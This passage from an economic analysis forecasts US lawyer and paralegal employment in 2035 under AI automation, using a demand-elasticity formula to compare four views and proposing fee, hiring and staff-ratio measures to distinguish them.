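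The forecast of 1.5 million is the hardest to believe because clients would have to buy 4.6 times as much legal work each. Moini estimates that 80 percent of Americans cannot afford a lawyer. If all of them became clients and bought as much as today's clients do, individuals would buy five times as much legal work. Total demand would rise by less, because companies buy a great deal of legal work and already have lawyers.

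Law schools could not train that many people in time either. The bureau expects 31,500 openings for lawyers a year, about 3,600 from growth and about 28,000 to replace lawyers who leave the profession. The class of 2025 had 36,206 graduates. If classes stayed that size and every graduate became a lawyer, the profession would gain about 8,300 people a year and reach 956,000 in 2035. To reach 1.5 million, schools would have to produce about 86,000 graduates a year, starting immediately. If demand grew that fast, lawyers' pay would rise long before their numbers did, and higher fees would then reduce demand.

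The lower forecasts for u = 0.36 also assume that AI takes over much of the time lawyers spend with clients, witnesses and courts. Lawyers at the largest firms spend about 56 percent of their billed hours reading, thinking and writing. If AI cut only those hours, to a fifth of their current level, u would be 0.55, and the forecasts would range from 668,000 with an elasticity of 0.5 to 1,211,000 with an elasticity of 1.5.

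Timing could also shrink the differences between the forecasts. If half of the legal market has reached u = 0.36 by 2035 and the other half has not changed, the displacement forecast is 720,000 instead of 540,000, and the expansion forecast is 1,199,000 instead of 1,499,000.

### The same forecast for support staff

Paralegals and legal secretaries together held 532,500 jobs in 2024. Unlike lawyers, they have little effect on the price of a legal matter. Lawyers outnumber them, and a paralegal earns about 40 percent of what a lawyer does, so clients pay mostly for lawyers' time. If AI does a paralegal's research, the client's bill falls only a little, which attracts few new clients. Demand for paralegals and secretaries therefore depends on how much the price of lawyers' work falls.

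If v is the fraction of staff time that each matter still needs, the formula becomes

staff in 2035 = 532,500 × G × L × u^(−e) × v

Research, document preparation, filing and scheduling make up most of these workers' jobs. So suppose AI cuts the time needed for 80 percent of their work to a fifth, which makes v 0.36. The columns show the two cases for lawyers.

| View | Lawyers' u = 0.85 | Lawyers' u = 0.36 |
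|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 254,000 | 923,000 |
| Institutions | 235,000 | 554,000 |
| Displacement | 216,000 | 332,000 |
| New-kind | Not its scenario | 231,000 |

In the first column, support staff lose more than half of their jobs on every view, including the expansion view. This happens when a machine does most of one occupation's work but little of the work around it, as happened to scriveners with the typewriter. Cheaper lawyers could save support jobs in the second column, but the 923,000 figure depends on the same 1.5 million lawyers, whom law schools could not train.

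The formula assumes that staff keep all the work AI doesn't do. Lawyers took over typing when they got computers, and they could also take over what remains of a paralegal's job. If they took half of that work, every figure in the table would halve. But Moini expects firms to hire people for new jobs such as checking AI-written work. If paralegals got those jobs, v would be higher than 0.36.

The bureau's projections imply 524,100 paralegals and legal secretaries in 2034, about twice the figures in the first column. They can be right only if AI saves support staff much less time than it already appears able to, or if firms find those staff a lot of other work.

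### Where the formula stops working

The formula gives absurd results as AI approaches doing the whole job. If u fell to 0.01 and e stayed at 1.5, clients would buy 1,000 times as many contracts, more than people could read, let alone negotiate.

If there is a limit to how much legal work people can use, job growth could eventually reverse. Suppose they never want more than five times today's amount. With an elasticity of 1.5, lawyers' jobs grow as AI improves until u falls to about 0.34, when employment is 1.7 times its old level. After that, clients stop buying more, and each further saving reduces employment. It returns to its old level when u reaches 0.2 and falls to half that level at 0.1. The expansion view could therefore be right for several years and then quickly become wrong. Bessen found a similar pattern in textiles, steel and cars, though over a much longer period.

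The formula also assumes that lawyers do whatever legal work AI leaves to people. Self-represented plaintiffs who draft complaints with a chatbot already break this assumption. In the new-kind row of the table, demand for legal work grows as fast as in the expansion row, but lawyers keep only a quarter of it. They would need to keep about 60 percent for their numbers to hold steady. A boom in lawsuits therefore doesn't by itself show that the expansion view is right.

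### What would tell the views apart

The number of lawyers alone is a poor way to tell the four views apart, because three of them are consistent with modest growth over the next few years. Other measures distinguish them better.

| Measure | Expansion | Displacement | Institutions | New-kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for a routine matter | Falls, and many new clients appear | Falls, with few new clients | Hardly falls unless the rules change | Falls towards the cost of software |
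| Matters per lawyer | Rise | Rise | Stay level, with more work in each | Rise at first, then many matters have no lawyer |
| Graduate hiring | Grows | Holds steady or slips | Follows changes in the law | Falls in law and other professions at once |
| Support staff per 100 lawyers | Holds up as firms create new jobs | Falls steadily | Depends on who may own firms | May hold, because both groups shrink |

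Fees are the most useful of these figures and the hardest to collect. The best series would track the price of a service that changes little from year to year, such as an uncontested divorce or a simple will. Hourly rates are unsuitable because they can rise while contracts get cheaper. If the price of such a service fell by a third and the number of people paying a lawyer for it barely changed, that would be evidence against the expansion view for that kind of work. Business clients might still respond differently.

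The number of matters per lawyer can mislead without a measure of the work in each matter. A lawyer who handles as many lawsuits as before but files twice as many motions in each is in the arms race that Curl and colleagues describe. Shah and Levy's docket counts already show signs of this.

The most direct test of the institutions view would be to compare Arizona, which lets nonlawyers own law firms, with states that don't. If fees fell much faster in Arizona, the ownership rules would be the most likely reason. If fees fell equally everywhere, the rules would matter less than Curl and colleagues think. If clients in every state stopped using lawyers for routine matters, that would support the new-kind view.

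The staff ratio starts at 62 paralegals and legal secretaries per 100 lawyers, and the bureau's projections imply a fall only to 58 by 2034. A fall to 40 within a few years would fit the displacement view, but only if the number of lawyers held up and firms were doing without the work or giving it to AI, rather than sending it to contractors.

A decline in legal jobs will probably appear first in graduate hiring, but the share of each class that finds legal work is a better guide than the number of jobs. The class of 2026 is the first in which most students started law school after ChatGPT's release, so from now on fear of AI could change how many people apply. A smaller class with a high employment rate might mean that students had stayed away from a profession that still had jobs for them. Forecasters trying to tell the new-kind view from the displacement view would also need to watch graduate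 hiring in finance and consulting, which Amodei expects to weaken at the same time as hiring in law.
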